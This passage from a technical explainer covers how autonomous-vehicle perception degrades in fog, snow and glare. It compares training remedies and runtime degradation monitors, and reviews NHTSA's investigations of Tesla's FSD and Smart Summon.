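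Later frames can reveal some of those misses. If a car travelling at 25 mph first detects a stationary pedestrian at 30 metres, he was 58 metres away 2.5 seconds earlier. Software can trace his position back and select the frames in which the detector missed him. Disagreement between sensors can also indicate a miss. Neither method finds a person whom every sensor missed throughout. The selected frames belong in the training set rather than the test set, because a test set made of known failures would exaggerate the failure rate.

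Targeted recordings can also create new shortcuts. If all 5,000 foggy frames come from three mornings on one road, the model may learn that road along with the fog. Testing on fog from another place would expose this.

### Augmentation

Augmentation means altering training images in ways that leave their labels valid. A well-known early method, AugMix, dates from 2019 and was designed for image classifiers:

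1. Make several copies of an image and put each through a short random series of simple changes, such as rotating it or reducing its range of colours.
2. Blend the copies in random proportions, then blend the result with the original.
3. Train the classifier on the original and two such blends, with a penalty if its predictions for the three differ.

The penalty uses entropy, a measure of how uncertain a prediction is:

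*H* = −Σ *p* log₂ *p*

Here *p* is the probability the classifier assigns to each class. The penalty, called the Jensen–Shannon divergence, is the entropy of the average prediction minus the average entropy of the three predictions. If the three predictions assign "pedestrian" 90%, 60% and 30%, with the rest going to "post", the average is 60% and the penalty is 0.97 − 0.77 = 0.20 bits. If all three assign it 90%, the penalty is zero.

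*A Systematic Review of Robustness in Deep Learning for Computer Vision* (2021) credits AugMix with improving on earlier ways of mixing images, but warns that training on some corruptions can lower accuracy on others. Mintun, Kirillov and Xie (2021) offer an explanation in *On Interaction Between Augmentations and Corruptions in Natural Corruption Robustness*. They found that classifiers performed better on a test corruption the closer it was to the most similar augmentation, measured using features computed from the altered images. When they chose test corruptions that looked unlike those in ImageNet-C, several recent augmentation methods lost much of their benefit.

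Driving detectors show a similar pattern. Training on simulated corruptions helped Xie and colleagues' detectors far more in simulated snow than on real night scenes, as described earlier. The gain in real rain was also small, from 32.0 to 33.0 for a detector trained in dry weather. With dropped frames, DETR3D's score fell from 26.0 to 24.6 after corruption training, even though the training had included that fault, because altering images cannot replace a missing view.

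### Synthetic weather from physical models

A physical model can imitate a particular kind of weather more closely than general image changes can. *Fog Simulation on Real LiDAR Point Clouds for 3D Object Detection* (2021) describes a method for adding fog to clear lidar recordings. For each point, the method weakens the object's return using the formula given earlier for lidar in fog, then calculates the strongest return from the fog itself. If the fog's return is stronger, the method moves the point to roughly the distance of that return. Otherwise, it keeps the point in place with the weakened return.

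The researchers trained five detectors with simulated visibility from unlimited down to 50 metres, and tested them on recordings of real dense fog. All five improved at detecting cars, by 1.0 to 4.6 points. The score of the best detector, PV-RCNN, rose from 46.0 to 47.4, but it had been 77.1 in clear weather, so the simulation recovered only about 4% of the difference. No training could recover all of that difference, because the fog had blocked the laser light. PV-RCNN's score for pedestrians fell from 41.9 to 40.7, but this may be chance, because the test included only 490 pedestrians.

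*LiDAR Snowfall Simulation for Robust 3D Object Detection* (2022) applies the same approach to snowflakes and wet roads. Training on the simulated data improved all seven detectors tested in real heavy snowfall. PV-RCNN's score rose from 39.7 to 41.8, compared with 45.4 in clear weather. These scores use a stricter matching rule than the fog scores. Training on simulated fog instead changed the detectors' scores in heavy snow by between −1.5 and +0.6 points, so even a good physical model of one kind of weather may not help with another.

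### Weather from generative models

Generative models learn from recordings how weather looks, so they can add spray, reflections and settled snow without a formula for each. NVIDIA's *Cosmos-Drive-Dreams* (2025) starts with a map and the labelled boxes from a real drive. A language model rewrites the scene description to include rain, snow, fog or night, and a video model generates matching footage. Another model discards clips with visible faults, about 3% of the total. The new video reuses the original labels.

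Training on these videos did improve results in recorded bad weather. In fog, a one-camera detector gained most when it had few real clips to learn from (the scores are a form of average precision that tolerates some error in distance):

| Real training clips | Real clips only | Equal numbers of real and synthetic clips |
|---|---|---|
| 2,000, one camera | 26.5 | 30.8 |
| 20,000, one camera | 41.8 | 44.2 |
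| 2,000, six cameras | 32.0 | 31.7 |

Using ten times as many real clips raised the score by 15.3 points, over three times the gain from synthetic video. With six cameras, using one synthetic clip for every two real ones gave a score of 32.8, but using equal numbers gave 31.7, slightly worse than using no synthetic clips. In a separate test of lane detection in rain and fog, ordinary image alterations produced about half the gain that generated videos did.

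Results from other studies vary. *WeatherGen* (2025) reports that replacing 256 of 3,469 clear lidar frames with generated weather frames gave better results than physical simulation on 18 of 21 measures. *Object detection in adverse weather conditions for autonomous vehicles using Instruct Pix2Pix* (2025) found that images altered by a generative model helped an older detector, Faster R-CNN, more than they helped the YOLO family. In the Bosch study, a detector trained on simulator-based weather scored 33.9 in ACDC's bad conditions, and adding a generative step to make the simulated scenes more realistic lowered the score to 32.5. Training with simple image alterations gave 33.3, and training on real bad weather gave 39.1.

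Some newer work leaves open whether training on generated bad weather improves detection in real bad weather. *AutoAWG* (2026) reports that average precision on nuScenes rose from 35.5 to 37.5, but does not give the gain in bad weather separately. Its generator can also produce fog and snow, which the nuScenes test does not contain. In *RealWeather*, Ning, Wang and colleagues (2026) trained a video model on 7,000 recordings of bad weather and rewarded it for keeping lane markings, vehicles and pedestrians in place. The overlap between these objects before and after a change of weather rose from 0.54 to 0.69. In their main experiments, they measured the videos' realism and fidelity but did not train a detector on them.

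Adding realistic fog to a training image can make a label wrong, just as altering the labelled object does. At a visibility of 50 metres, a pedestrian 100 metres away keeps only 0.25% of his contrast. If his label remains, training rewards the detector for reporting a person it cannot see, which may increase false detections. Developers should remove labels for objects that the weather has hidden from every sensor.

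### Large-scale pretraining

To test pretraining as a remedy, Xie and colleagues used CLIP as the backbone of BEVDet, a camera detector. The backbone is the part of the network that extracts features from the image. CLIP had already learned by matching pictures with their captions. The researchers first trained the rest of the detector with CLIP frozen, then trained everything together. Without the first step, errors from the untrained part can overwrite useful features in the backbone.

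| Backbone | Trained on the test corruptions | Clean score | Share kept under corruption |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | No | 35.0 | 58.5% |
| CLIP, kept frozen | No | 22.2 | 52.6% |
| CLIP, trained in two steps | No | 37.1 | 61.2% |
| Original | Yes | 33.3 | 82.1% |
| CLIP, trained in two steps | Yes | 36.7 | 84.3% |

CLIP improved the clean score and added two or three percentage points to the share kept. Training on the same corruptions used in the benchmark added about 23 points, and so accounts for most of the robustness in the last row.

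Xie and colleagues also show that pretraining doesn't help with every corruption. Starting another version of BEVDet from a backbone already trained for object detection helped in darkness and motion blur, but reduced the share of its performance that the model kept in fog from 64% to 55%.

Newer models give stronger evidence from real weather. Shapiro and colleagues cite ACDC scores of 77.6 for REIN and 77.9 for VLTSeg. Both models use large pretrained backbones, and neither had trained on ACDC. Several older methods scored between 56 and about 73, despite training on unlabelled images of ACDC's bad weather. But REIN gained several points when the Bosch researchers added images of real bad weather to its training, and night remained by far its weakest condition. Pretraining therefore reduces the need for targeted data but does not remove it.

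It is unclear how much of this benefit comes from pictures that already show the test conditions, since large image collections contain many snowy and night-time streets. This is fine if the aim is to handle ordinary snow, but it makes the scores weak evidence about conditions that people rarely photograph, such as mud on a bumper camera. The training pictures can also include the test scenes themselves. Xie and colleagues found that the published versions of PolarFormer and SRCN3D started from a network trained on the nuScenes test scenes, so they retrained both from a different starting point. Researchers could measure the effect of coverage by removing foggy pictures from a pretraining set, training again and comparing the results in fog, but this would be very expensive for a large model.

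In November release notes reproduced in Teslarati's *Tesla Full Self-Driving v15 rollout begins* (2026), Tesla claims that a vision encoder trained on millions of internet videos improved the "critical intervention rate by 25x". The notes don't define a critical intervention or give mileage or results by weather. Even if the figure is right, the system may not have improved in fog. For example, if interventions over the same distance fell from 100 to 4, the overall rate would improve 25-fold even if the number in fog stayed at 2.

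### Restoring the image first

Developers can leave the detector unchanged and add a network that first removes fog, rain or snow from the image. The cleaned image may look much better to a person without helping the detector. *Task-Sensitive Geometry of Representation Transfer for Object Detection under Image Degradation* (2026) cites a 2024 comparison by Gupta and colleagues of real-weather training, synthetic weather and image cleaning, in which cleaned images did not necessarily give the best detection.

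Image-restoration networks often learn to minimise the average squared error in each pixel. Suppose a blurred patch in fog has a 10% chance of being a pedestrian with a brightness of 40, and a 90% chance of being road with a brightness of 120. The output with the lowest expected error is 0.1 × 40 + 0.9 × 120 = 112. If the patch is a pedestrian, the restored picture shows him almost as bright as the road. Networks that produce sharper pictures avoid this averaging but may invent details. Either way, unless developers also train the detector on restored images, it receives a kind of image that was not in its training data.

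Cleaning lidar data carries a similar risk. In the snowfall study, a filter that removes isolated points lowered the scores of all seven detectors in heavy snow, because it also deleted points on real objects. It did more harm in clear weather, where PV-RCNN's score fell from 45.4 to 41.4. In the fog study, a different filter kept only points that appeared in both the strongest and the last return of each laser pulse. It raised all five detectors' scores for cars by 0.2 to 0.6 points. This filter had an advantage over the first because it used the second return, which the detectors did not have.

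Restoration is therefore most useful when it draws on extra measurements or when developers train it together with the detector. It also takes time, and at 40 mph an extra 50 milliseconds of processing adds 0.9 metres to the stopping distance.

### Adapting during use

The simplest way to adapt a model on the road is to recompute its normalisation statistics, as an earlier section described for fog. This needs no labels, but it fails when a batch mixes conditions. In the earlier example, statistics from foggy images alone restored the normalised value of a pedestrian's outline to 2. If half the batch is clear and half foggy, the mean becomes 7.1 and the standard deviation 4.2, so the same outline, with a strength of 7.6, gets a normalised value of only 0.1. A car driving in and out of fog banks could easily produce such a batch.

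*Tent* (2020) goes further by also adjusting the scale and offset that a network applies after normalisation, to lower the entropy of its predictions. This makes the predictions more confident, which helps if most of them are already right. The method reduced errors on several kinds of shifted data, including corrupted images, but it needs a batch of images to adapt and cannot work from a single one.

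However, confidence is a poor substitute for labels. Suppose a batch contains nine patches of road and one pedestrian. The network gives each road patch a 10% chance of being a pedestrian, and gives the real pedestrian 55%. For simplicity, assume adaptation changes only one offset, which is added to every "pedestrian" score before the softmax. Lowering the offset by 0.5 reduces the road patches to 6% and the pedestrian to 43%. Total entropy falls from 5.2 bits to 4.0, which is an improvement by the method's measure, but the network now misses the pedestrian. Further steps push every prediction towards "road", where the entropy approaches zero. This is more likely to happen during a long drive on an empty road.

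Researchers call this outcome collapse, and several experiments have produced it. *RDumb* (2023) shows that accuracy can rise and then collapse, even in a simple linear model. The adapted weights grow throughout, but the growth becomes obvious only after accuracy has fallen, so watching the weights gives no useful warning. *The Entropy Enigma* (2024) cites the same finding and describes accuracy dropping to chance. In *Ranked Entropy Minimization for Continual Test-Time Adaptation* (2025), Tent failed when a changing stream of images reached its third type of corruption.

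A more recent test was more favourable. *When Test-Time Adaptation Helps, Harms, or Becomes Inactive* (2026) compared three methods on small corrupted pictures. Tent had the largest average gain, and none of the three collapsed over 256 batches without a reset. The test may have been too short for a collapse to appear. With 64 images per batch, for example, 256 batches would be 16,384 images, which the six nuScenes cameras record in less than four minutes.

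Developers can limit the damage by regularly restoring the original weights, as *RDumb* proposes. Each reset discards any useful adaptation, and between resets the car still runs a model that nobody has tested. Two cars with the same software could also respond differently to the same pedestrian because one had just left a tunnel.

### Conditions nobody listed

The methods differ most in what developers have to know before the car meets a condition:

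| Method | Needed in advance | Where it helps | How failure shows |
|---|---|---|---|
| Targeted recordings | The condition and where to find it | That condition on similar roads | Good scores on the new recordings, poor ones elsewhere |
| Augmentation | Roughly how the condition changes an image | Corruptions similar to those in training | Large gains in simulation, small ones in real weather |
| Physical simulation | The physics of the weather and the sensor | The simulated weather, modestly | No gain, or a loss, in other weather |
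| Generated weather | Real examples to train the generator | Small sets of real data | Gains shrink as real data grow; labels no longer fit the images |
| Pretraining | No particular condition | Many changes common in photographs | Good scores on familiar test scenes, failures on rare conditions |
| Restoration | The type of degradation | When extra measurements are available | Clean images with missing or invented objects |
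| Adaptation during use | No particular condition, but many images once it begins | Steady, uniform changes | Confidence rises while accuracy falls |

Pretraining is the best of these defences against a condition nobody anticipated, because it can work from the first frame. Adaptation can also respond, but it takes time, and a sudden cloud of dust may pass before adaptation helps. Searching fleet recordings for missed objects can reveal a new condition only after a car has encountered it. None of these methods adds a class, so a detector with no class for standing water still needs new labels and a new output to recognise it.

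Developers can estimate how well their training prepares a model for unexpected conditions by leaving out a known condition and then testing on it. For example, they could exclude all snow from the labelled data, augmentation and simulation, then test the model on recorded snow. If a pretrained backbone has already learned from snowy images, the estimate will be too high, so a rarer condition such as volcanic ash or a damaged lens would make a stricter test.

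## Detecting degraded perception while the system runs

Even with better sensors and training, a perception model still fails in some conditions, so a car has to detect those conditions as it drives. Degradation detection does this with one or more monitors, each of which measures a quantity such as radar noise or image sharpness and raises an alarm when the measurement crosses a threshold.

### What each monitor measures

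Sensor self-checks find dead, frozen and blocked sensors. Software can compare timestamps to catch a camera that repeats old frames, watch a radar's noise floor for interference, or look for a patch of the image that stays the same while the car moves, which suggests mud on the lens. These checks miss fog, because a camera in fog still works as built. They may also miss a thin film of water, which can blur the picture without freezing any part of it.

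**Visibility estimates.** Software can estimate visibility from lane markings because they look much alike and it can calculate their distance. If the markings have a contrast of 0.50 at 20 metres and 0.27 at 40, then by the fog formula given earlier, exp(−20*β*) is 0.27/0.50. That makes *β* about 0.031 per metre and visibility about 97 metres. The estimate covers only the stretch of road with the measured markings, so it misses a dust cloud that starts 80 metres ahead. It can also miss glare that hides a pedestrian below the sun but leaves the markings clear.

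A system can detect some perception failures by comparing its sensors. If the radar reports a car at 60 metres and the camera detector lists nothing there, one of them is wrong. This check catches fewer misses when the sensors tend to miss the same objects. In the earlier invented example, a camera and a lidar each missed 30% of objects in fog. If those misses are independent, the lidar detects 21 of every 30 objects that the camera misses, and both sensors miss the other 9. If fog hides the same objects from both, the comparison catches none of the 30. A car with only cameras has to compare overlapping views or successive frames, or check what the cameras detect against a map.

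**Model uncertainty.** If separately trained copies of a detector disagree about a blurred shape, perception may be degraded. Comparing the copies misses the confident errors described earlier, including those that all the copies share.

**Out-of-distribution scores.** These measure how far the current input is from the training data. A common one is the Mahalanobis distance *D*:

*D*² = (*z* − *μ*)ᵀ Σ⁻¹ (*z* − *μ*)

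Here *z* is the list of features the network computes from the input, *μ* is their average in training, and Σ describes how they vary together. With one feature, *D* is the number of standard deviations from the average. The edge-strength feature used earlier had a mean of 10 and a standard deviation of 4 on clean images, and a typical value of 4.2 in fog. The foggy value is 1.45 standard deviations from the mean, so it would pass as normal under a threshold of 1.96, which flags 5% of clean values. Averaging 100 independent patches of the image reduces the standard deviation to 0.4, which puts the fog 14.5 standard deviations away. A monitor can therefore easily detect fog across a whole image, but that result gives no evidence about one faint pedestrian in it.

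Some monitors use a network that estimates how probable an image is. *Do Deep Generative Models Know What They Don't Know?* (Nalisnick, Matsukawa and colleagues, 2019) showed that networks trained on photographs of animals and vehicles can give higher probabilities to pictures of house numbers than to the kind of photographs they were trained on. One likely reason is that these networks favour smooth images. Fog makes images smoother, so such a monitor could rate a foggy road as more normal than a clear one.

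The score measures how unusual an input is, rather than whether the detector's output is wrong. A new billboard may raise the score even though the detector works well, while a pedestrian in a dark coat on a familiar street may not raise it even if the detector misses them.

### The object that leaves no trace

If a pedestrian leaves no trace in the sensor data, the frame is identical to one of an empty road, so a monitor that uses only that frame cannot detect the pedestrian. At best, it can estimate how likely the detector would have been to find a pedestrian if one had been there.

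That estimate is still valuable. Suppose there is a 1% chance that a pedestrian is standing 50 to 60 metres ahead. If the detector finds a share *q* of pedestrians at that distance and has reported none, the chance that one is there anyway is

0.01 × (1 − *q*) / (0.01 × (1 − *q*) + 0.99)

In the earlier invented test results, *q* was 94% in clear air and 22% at a visibility of 100 metres. The chance of an undetected pedestrian is then 0.06% in clear air and 0.78% in fog. The planner receives an empty list in both cases, but the risk is 13 times higher in fog. A more useful output would mark each area ahead as free, occupied or unobserved, so that the planner could slow down for unobserved areas.

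A vehicle can measure its detection rate during a drive by comparing its detections with mapped landmarks. If the map shows that ten road signs should have come into view in the last minute and the detector found four, perception is clearly degraded. The detector is probably missing an even larger share of pedestrians, because signs are large and reflective. This check needs an accurate map and provides little information on a road with few signs.

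### Detection rates and false alarms

A detection rate means little without the false-alarm rate at the same threshold. In *Enhancing the Reliability of Out-of-distribution Image Detection in Neural Networks* (2018), Liang, Li and Srikant trained a classifier on small pictures of ten kinds of object, then mixed in pictures from another collection. They set the threshold to accept 95% of the familiar pictures, for a false-alarm rate of 5%. A monitor using the classifier's ordinary confidence missed 34.7% of the unfamiliar pictures. Their method, which rescales the classifier's scores and slightly alters each picture first, missed 4.3%.

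Road scenes are harder, because the unexpected object may fill only a small part of the image. Fishyscapes, a benchmark from 2019, measures how well networks mark such objects pixel by pixel. A monitor based on confidence, set to catch 95% of the pixels on lost cargo and similar objects, also flagged about 45% of ordinary pixels. *Standardized Max Logits* (2021), which adjusts the scores separately for each class, cut this to about 22%.

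Even a false-alarm rate of 5% per frame would be useless in a car, because at twelve frames a second it would produce 36 false alarms a minute. A better monitor might flag 80% of foggy frames and 1% of clear ones, with the software raising an alarm only when at least four of the last six frames are flagged. If the frames were independent, this system would detect fog in 90% of half-second windows and give a false alarm roughly once in 160 hours. Real frames are far from independent, since a low sun that triggers one false flag will often trigger the next fifty. The filter can also delay an alarm by up to half a second.

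Because dense fog is rare, even a good monitor can give mostly false alarms. Suppose fog is present in 0.5% of driving minutes. If the monitor detects it in 95% of those minutes and gives a false alarm in 1% of the others, about 32% of its alarms are genuine. Drivers may learn to ignore an alarm that is wrong this often.

### The time budget

A car travelling at 30 m/s (67 mph) in 100-metre visibility would reach a stationary obstacle 3.3 seconds after it came into view. Within those 100 metres, the system has to recognise the danger and alert the driver, who then has to react and stop the car. Braking at 7 m/s² on a dry road takes 64 metres, which leaves 36 metres, or 1.2 seconds, for everything else. Braking at 4 m/s² on a wet road takes 112 metres, so the car cannot stop in time even if braking starts at once.

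Drivers usually need more than 1.2 seconds. Zhang, de Winter and colleagues (2019) combined 129 studies in *Determinants of take-over time from automated driving* and found an average takeover time of about 2.7 seconds. The table assumes that recognition and the alert take half a second, and that a driver already watching the road needs 1.5 seconds.

| Who brakes | Delay before braking | Dry road | Wet road |
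|---|---|---|---|
| The car | 0.5 s | Stops 21 m short | Hits at 15 m/s |
| A driver watching the road | 2.0 s | Hits at 18 m/s | Hits at 24 m/s |
| A driver with the average takeover time | 3.2 s | Hits at 29 m/s | Hits at 29 m/s |

A moving obstacle allows more time. The car would take ten seconds to reach a vehicle 100 metres ahead travelling at 20 m/s. But contrast is so low at the limit of visibility that many detectors would not detect the object until it was closer.

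An alarm that waits for an obstacle therefore comes too late at this speed. The monitor has to react to the fog itself, early enough for the car to slow to a speed from which it can stop within the visible distance. With visibility *V*, delay *t* and braking rate *a*, that speed is

*v* = *a* × (√(*t*² + 2*V*/*a*) − *t*)

On a wet road, with the one-second delay used earlier for automatic braking, the limits are:

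| Visibility | The car brakes after 1 s | The driver brakes after 3.2 s |
|---|---|---|
| 200 m | 81 mph | 65 mph |
| 100 m | 55 mph | 41 mph |
| 50 m | 37 mph | 24 mph |

### NHTSA's investigation of Tesla

Tesla's Full Self-Driving (FSD) steers, brakes and accelerates, but it is a level 2 system, so the driver has to watch the road and take over when necessary. Tesla added a way to detect degraded perception in a software update when it began moving to cameras alone in mid-2021.

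On 17 October 2024, NHTSA opened a preliminary evaluation of about 2.4 million Teslas. NHTSA's *Information Request ID PE24031-01* (2024) cites four crashes, one of them fatal, in conditions such as sun glare, fog and airborne dust. The alleged defect at that stage was that Full Self-Driving (FSD) failed to fully detect reduced visibility or respond to it properly. NHTSA was also concerned that drivers might not realise they were responsible for judging whether conditions suited the system.

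On 18 March 2026, NHTSA upgraded the case to an engineering analysis, EA26002, which covers an estimated 3,203,754 vehicles. This is the last step before the agency closes a case or presses for a recall, according to Electrek's *NHTSA targets Tesla’s ‘Radar Saves Us’ document in FSD crash probe* (2026). The alleged defect is now specifically that degradation detection fails to recognise poor visibility and warn the driver. The agency's definition of reduced visibility excludes conditions that the car's own equipment can overcome, such as ordinary rain with wipers or darkness with headlights.

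NHTSA counts nine crashes, which killed one person and injured another. In the crashes it had reviewed, the system did not detect common conditions that impaired the cameras, or gave no alert until immediately before impact. Tesla's answers revealed additional crashes in similar surroundings, and in each one FSD had lost track of a vehicle ahead or never detected it. The agency says the data "raise concerns" about degradation detection, both in its original form and after an update, but it has not found that the vehicles have a safety defect.

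A lead vehicle hidden by glare or dust may leave no trace in the image, but the glare or dust usually affects a large area. A monitor could therefore, in principle, detect the poor visibility even when no detector could find the vehicle.

Tesla began developing the update on 28 June 2024, the day after it reported the fatal crash to NHTSA. Tesla concluded that the update "may have affected" three of the nine crashes if the cars had had it. According to an Associated Press report in Newsday (2026), Tesla told regulators that the three crashes would not have occurred with the update, a stronger claim than the one in NHTSA's documents. An earlier alert could affect a crash without preventing it, and even by the stronger claim, the update would not have changed the other six. In March 2026, NHTSA still did not know when Tesla had released the update or which cars had it.

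There may have been more than nine crashes. Tesla told NHTSA that limits in its data and labelling had prevented it from identifying relevant crashes consistently, and the agency believes this could have led to under-reporting. The fatal crash happened on 28 November 2023, seven months before Tesla reported it. By October 2025, NHTSA had opened a separate audit of Tesla's crash reports after finding numerous crashes that occurred "several months or more" before Tesla reported them (*Information Request ID AQ25002-01*, 2025). Owner complaints don't help identify missing crashes, because NHTSA's *Opening Resume ODI Report Identification Numbers* (2026) lists none for this case. The agency is also examining six more recent incidents that may be related.

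Nine crashes cannot show how often the monitor fails, because the public documents don't say how often it warned drivers in time or how far the cars drove in poor visibility. NHTSA's *Information Request ID EA26002-01* (2026), a letter of 2 July with 24 questions, asks for much of the missing evidence:

- **Timing.** Tesla has to give the intervals from the first appearance of an obscuring condition to its recognition, from recognition to an alert, and from the alert to disengagement. It also has to list conditions the system cannot recognise.
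- **Accuracy.** The letter requests counts of correct alarms, false alarms and misses for two monitors, the Legacy Vision Failsafe and the Vision Failsafe Ranker. It also asks how far FSD can detect objects in fog, smoke and glare.
- **Alerts.** In 2024, Tesla changed the colour of its "FSD Degraded" alert from red to yellow and removed the chime. NHTSA wants any study of how this affected drivers. A driver who has looked away can hear a chime but may not notice a yellow message.
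- **Radar.** Tesla had given the agency an internal document called "Radar Saves Us", and NHTSA wants the tests and discussions behind it. Electrek infers from the title that Tesla knew radar would help, but the contents are not public.

Tesla did not immediately respond to the Associated Press in March, so this account of its position relies on its other statements. In posts that NHTSA quotes, the company says FSD "can drive in whiteout conditions" and Elon Musk says it "can operate in all conditions". On an earnings call in April 2025, Tesla said that the "direct photon-counting" it had developed eliminates degradation from glare.

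"Photon-counting" probably means that the network receives the camera's raw readings instead of a processed picture. This could preserve faint detail. A raw image might have 4,096 brightness levels and an ordinary one 256, so an outline 8 raw levels brighter than its background differs by only half an ordinary level and may vanish in the conversion. But raw readings cannot recover detail in saturated pixels or restore contrast that dust removed before the light reached the lens. The claim that the feature "eliminates" severe glare is therefore too strong unless Tesla has also changed the sensor or its exposure. The letter asks which cars have the feature, whether it would have helped in each crash, and whether Tesla adjusted the alarm thresholds because of it. Relaxing the thresholds would reduce needless alerts, but the driver would get less warning if photon-counting worked less well than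 claimed.

Tesla's answers were due on 12 August. NHTSA's *Memo Granting IR Response Extension Request for EA26002-01* (2026) moved the deadline to 23 September for eight questions, including those on photon-counting, "Radar Saves Us" and the individual crashes. Answers about timing, accuracy and the changed alert were still due on 12 August. An October timeline in Digital Trends (2026) shows no outcome, and neither Tesla's answers nor a decision by the agency appears to be public.

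### Snow on the cameras

A smaller inquiry found the same problem at parking speed. Actually Smart Summon lets an owner move a Tesla across a car park from a phone. NHTSA's *Actually Smart Summon sessions resulting in low-speed impacts* (2026) counts 97 crashes, including two in snowy car parks with the forward cameras partly or fully covered. The system did not detect the blockage, and the cars hit parked vehicles. The phone app displayed the obstructed view, but neither user stopped the car.

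Tesla released two updates on 15 January 2025 to detect blocked cameras, and two more that month to reduce blockages missed because of snow or condensation. NHTSA closed its inquiry on 3 April 2026 because incidents were rare and minor, with no reported injuries, but added that closing the case did not rule out a defect. The closing document gives no miss rate or false-alarm rate for the improved check, so it doesn't show how well the updates work.

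### The cost of a cautious monitor

Google's eye-screening system in Thailand looks for diabetic retinopathy, an eye disease that can cause blindness, in photographs of the retina. Before grading a photograph, it checks the image quality and rejects any that is too poor. *A Human-Centered Evaluation of a Deep Learning System Deployed in Clinics for the Detection of Diabetic Retinopathy* (Beede, Baylor and colleagues, 2020) studied its use in 11 clinics. The strict quality check rejected 393 of the 1,838 images submitted in the first six months, or 21%.

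Many clinics had no room dark enough for patients' pupils to widen, so the photographs came out dim or blurred. Nurses said they could read some of the images the system rejected. Assuming one photograph per eye, 38% of patients would have had at least one rejected image if the rejections were independent, and 21% if both eyes always failed together.

Under the original protocol, a rejected image meant referral to a specialist, which could require the patient to travel a long way and lose a day's pay. The researchers later had an eye specialist review rejected images with the patient's records before making a referral. This reduced the burden of each rejection on patients without loosening the quality check.

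The best threshold depends on that cost. If *p* is the chance that the system's output is wrong, an alarm is worthwhile when

*p* > *F* / (*F* + *M*)

where *F* is the cost of a false alarm and *M* is the cost of a missed failure. If a miss costs 50 times as much as a false alarm, the system should raise the alarm whenever *p* exceeds 2%. If it costs only ten times as much, the threshold rises to 9%.

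If a car responds to alarms by braking, false alarms make it brake needlessly. In 2022, after about 300 complaints from drivers that their Teslas braked for no apparent reason, NHTSA opened an inquiry into nearly 695,000 of the cars. It closed the case in July 2026, according to Mint's *US auto-safety regulator closes Tesla 'phantom braking' probe into 6.95 lakh vehicles* (2026). After software updates, reported incidents fell to 45 in 2024, 19 in 2025 and three in the first part of 2026. Less needless braking is an improvement only if the cars don't also miss more real hazards. In its July letter, NHTSA asks Tesla about this trade-off for changes that reduced false braking in poor visibility.

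### Handing over, slowing down and stopping

Handing over to a driver is easy for the carmaker, but the driver may not be ready. Tesla checks attention with a cabin camera. Digital Trends reports that, according to the owner's manual, this monitoring does not activate in poor light or when sunglasses or a hat hide the driver's eyes. Drivers are most likely to wear sunglasses in low sun, when the forward cameras are also at risk from glare. According to Sözcü's *Tesla yeni yazılımını tanıttı*, the new version 15 of FSD extends the monitoring to more situations with hats and sunglasses but makes it less strict in the faster driving profiles.

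Promotion can also make drivers less ready. Topka (2025), who heads NHTSA's defects office, wrote to Tesla that one of its features might encourage drowsy people to use FSD. In October 2026, a Tesla hit a parked police car on a closed stretch of motorway in California, seriously injuring two officers. Digital Trends reports that the driver said he had been asleep with FSD on, though investigators had not confirmed that it was active. An alert 3.3 seconds before an obstacle would not help a sleeping driver much.

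The car can slow down without a driver's help, and it can do so gradually while the evidence is still weak. A false alarm that cuts the speed from 30 m/s to 18 m/s for ten seconds delays the trip by about four seconds. Slowing also adds some risk of being hit from behind. If a following driver at 30 m/s first sees the slower car 100 metres ahead, reacts in 1.5 seconds and brakes at 4 m/s², the gap shrinks by only 36 metres before the speeds match.

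If the car has instead stopped in the lane, the same driver needs 157 metres to stop and hits it at 21 m/s. Stopping is safest off the road, but the car has to find the hard shoulder and check that it is empty, so it must start pulling over while its sensors can still detect enough to get there. A car moving at walking pace in a car park can stop where it is, so Summon only needed to detect the snow.

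A driverless taxi needs to slow down and then reach a safe place to stop. Remote staff can help it choose a place, but they depend on the same cameras, so fog or mud that hides the road from the car probably hides it from them too.
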